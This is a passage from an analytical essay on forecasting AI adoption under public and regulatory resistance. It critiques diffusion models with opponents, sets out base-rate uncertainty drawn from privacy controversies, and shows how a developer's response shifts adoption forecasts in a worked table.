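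*Influence of Luddism on innovation diffusion* found that fast adoption provokes opposition and ends at a lower level, but opponents cause less of that result than they seem to. With the settings of two of the paper's examples, its equations give a final adoption of 81 percent when interested people adopt slowly and 44 percent when they adopt quickly. If nobody becomes an opponent, the same equations give 97 and 53 percent, so opponents reduce final adoption by 16 points in the slow case and 9 in the fast one. Most of the shortfall in the fast case arises because only people who are interested but have not yet adopted can interest others, and fast adoption soon leaves few of them. The model is therefore weak evidence that AI's rapid spread will itself lower its final level of adoption.

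None of these models includes a court, a regulator or a parliament. They assume resistance spreads between consumers, whereas in the privacy cases institutions caused most of the large effects. The models may help estimate the adoption ceiling for a voluntary product such as an office assistant, but they are of little use for police cameras or citizen scoring.

### The objection that the odds are guesses

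Numbers like 25 and 10 percent look more precise than they are. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) reports that base rates improve accuracy, but that forecasters who pick similar cases by judgement tend to pick the ones that come to mind easily. Privacy controversies come to mind easily, so forecasters may pick them too often.

Leaving resistance out of a forecast assumes that it has no chance of affecting adoption, which is hard to defend given the history of smart meters and DNA databases. It is better to test how much the uncertain odds matter. Three serious cases in eight are consistent with a true rate of 9 to 76 percent. Across that range, if the split between delay, lower ceiling and cancellation stays the same, the forecast in the worked example varies from 34 to 53 percent for year 5, but only from 71 to 79 percent for year 12. The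 year 12 forecast therefore depends little on the overall rate, though it remains sensitive to the share of serious cases that end in cancellation. These ranges account only for sampling error, and a biased choice of cases could make the error larger.

Forecasters can also check their odds later. If a forecaster gives each of twenty uses a 25 percent chance of delay, about five should be delayed, and a count of one or twelve would show that the odds were wrong.

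### The objection that resistance depends on developers

Resistance also depends on what companies do, as OpenAI's and DeepSeek's very different results with the same Italian regulator suggest. In Moldovan and Goldenberg's simulations, average final adoption rose from 76 to 86 percent when a firm won over ten well-connected supporters before it started advertising. The simulated supporters never change their minds, so a real firm should expect a smaller gain.

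The base rate already includes the developers' responses, since the past cases contain both companies that gave way and companies that did not. A forecaster who knows more about a particular developer can split the odds. Suppose that there is a 75 percent chance that the company in the worked example redesigns its product quickly:

| Company's response | No effect | Delay | Lower ceiling | Cancellation | Forecast, year 5 | Forecast, year 12 |
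|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick redesign (75% likely) | 70% | 22% | 6% | 2% | 47% | 78% |
| No redesign (25% likely) | 30% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 36% | 67% |

Averaging the two rows, weighted by their likelihoods, gives the original odds and the original forecasts of 44 and 75 percent. In this example, the company's response changes forecast adoption by 11 points at both dates. A published redesign is therefore a strong signal, and a forecaster who sees one should switch to the upper row without waiting to learn whether it has satisfied the critics.
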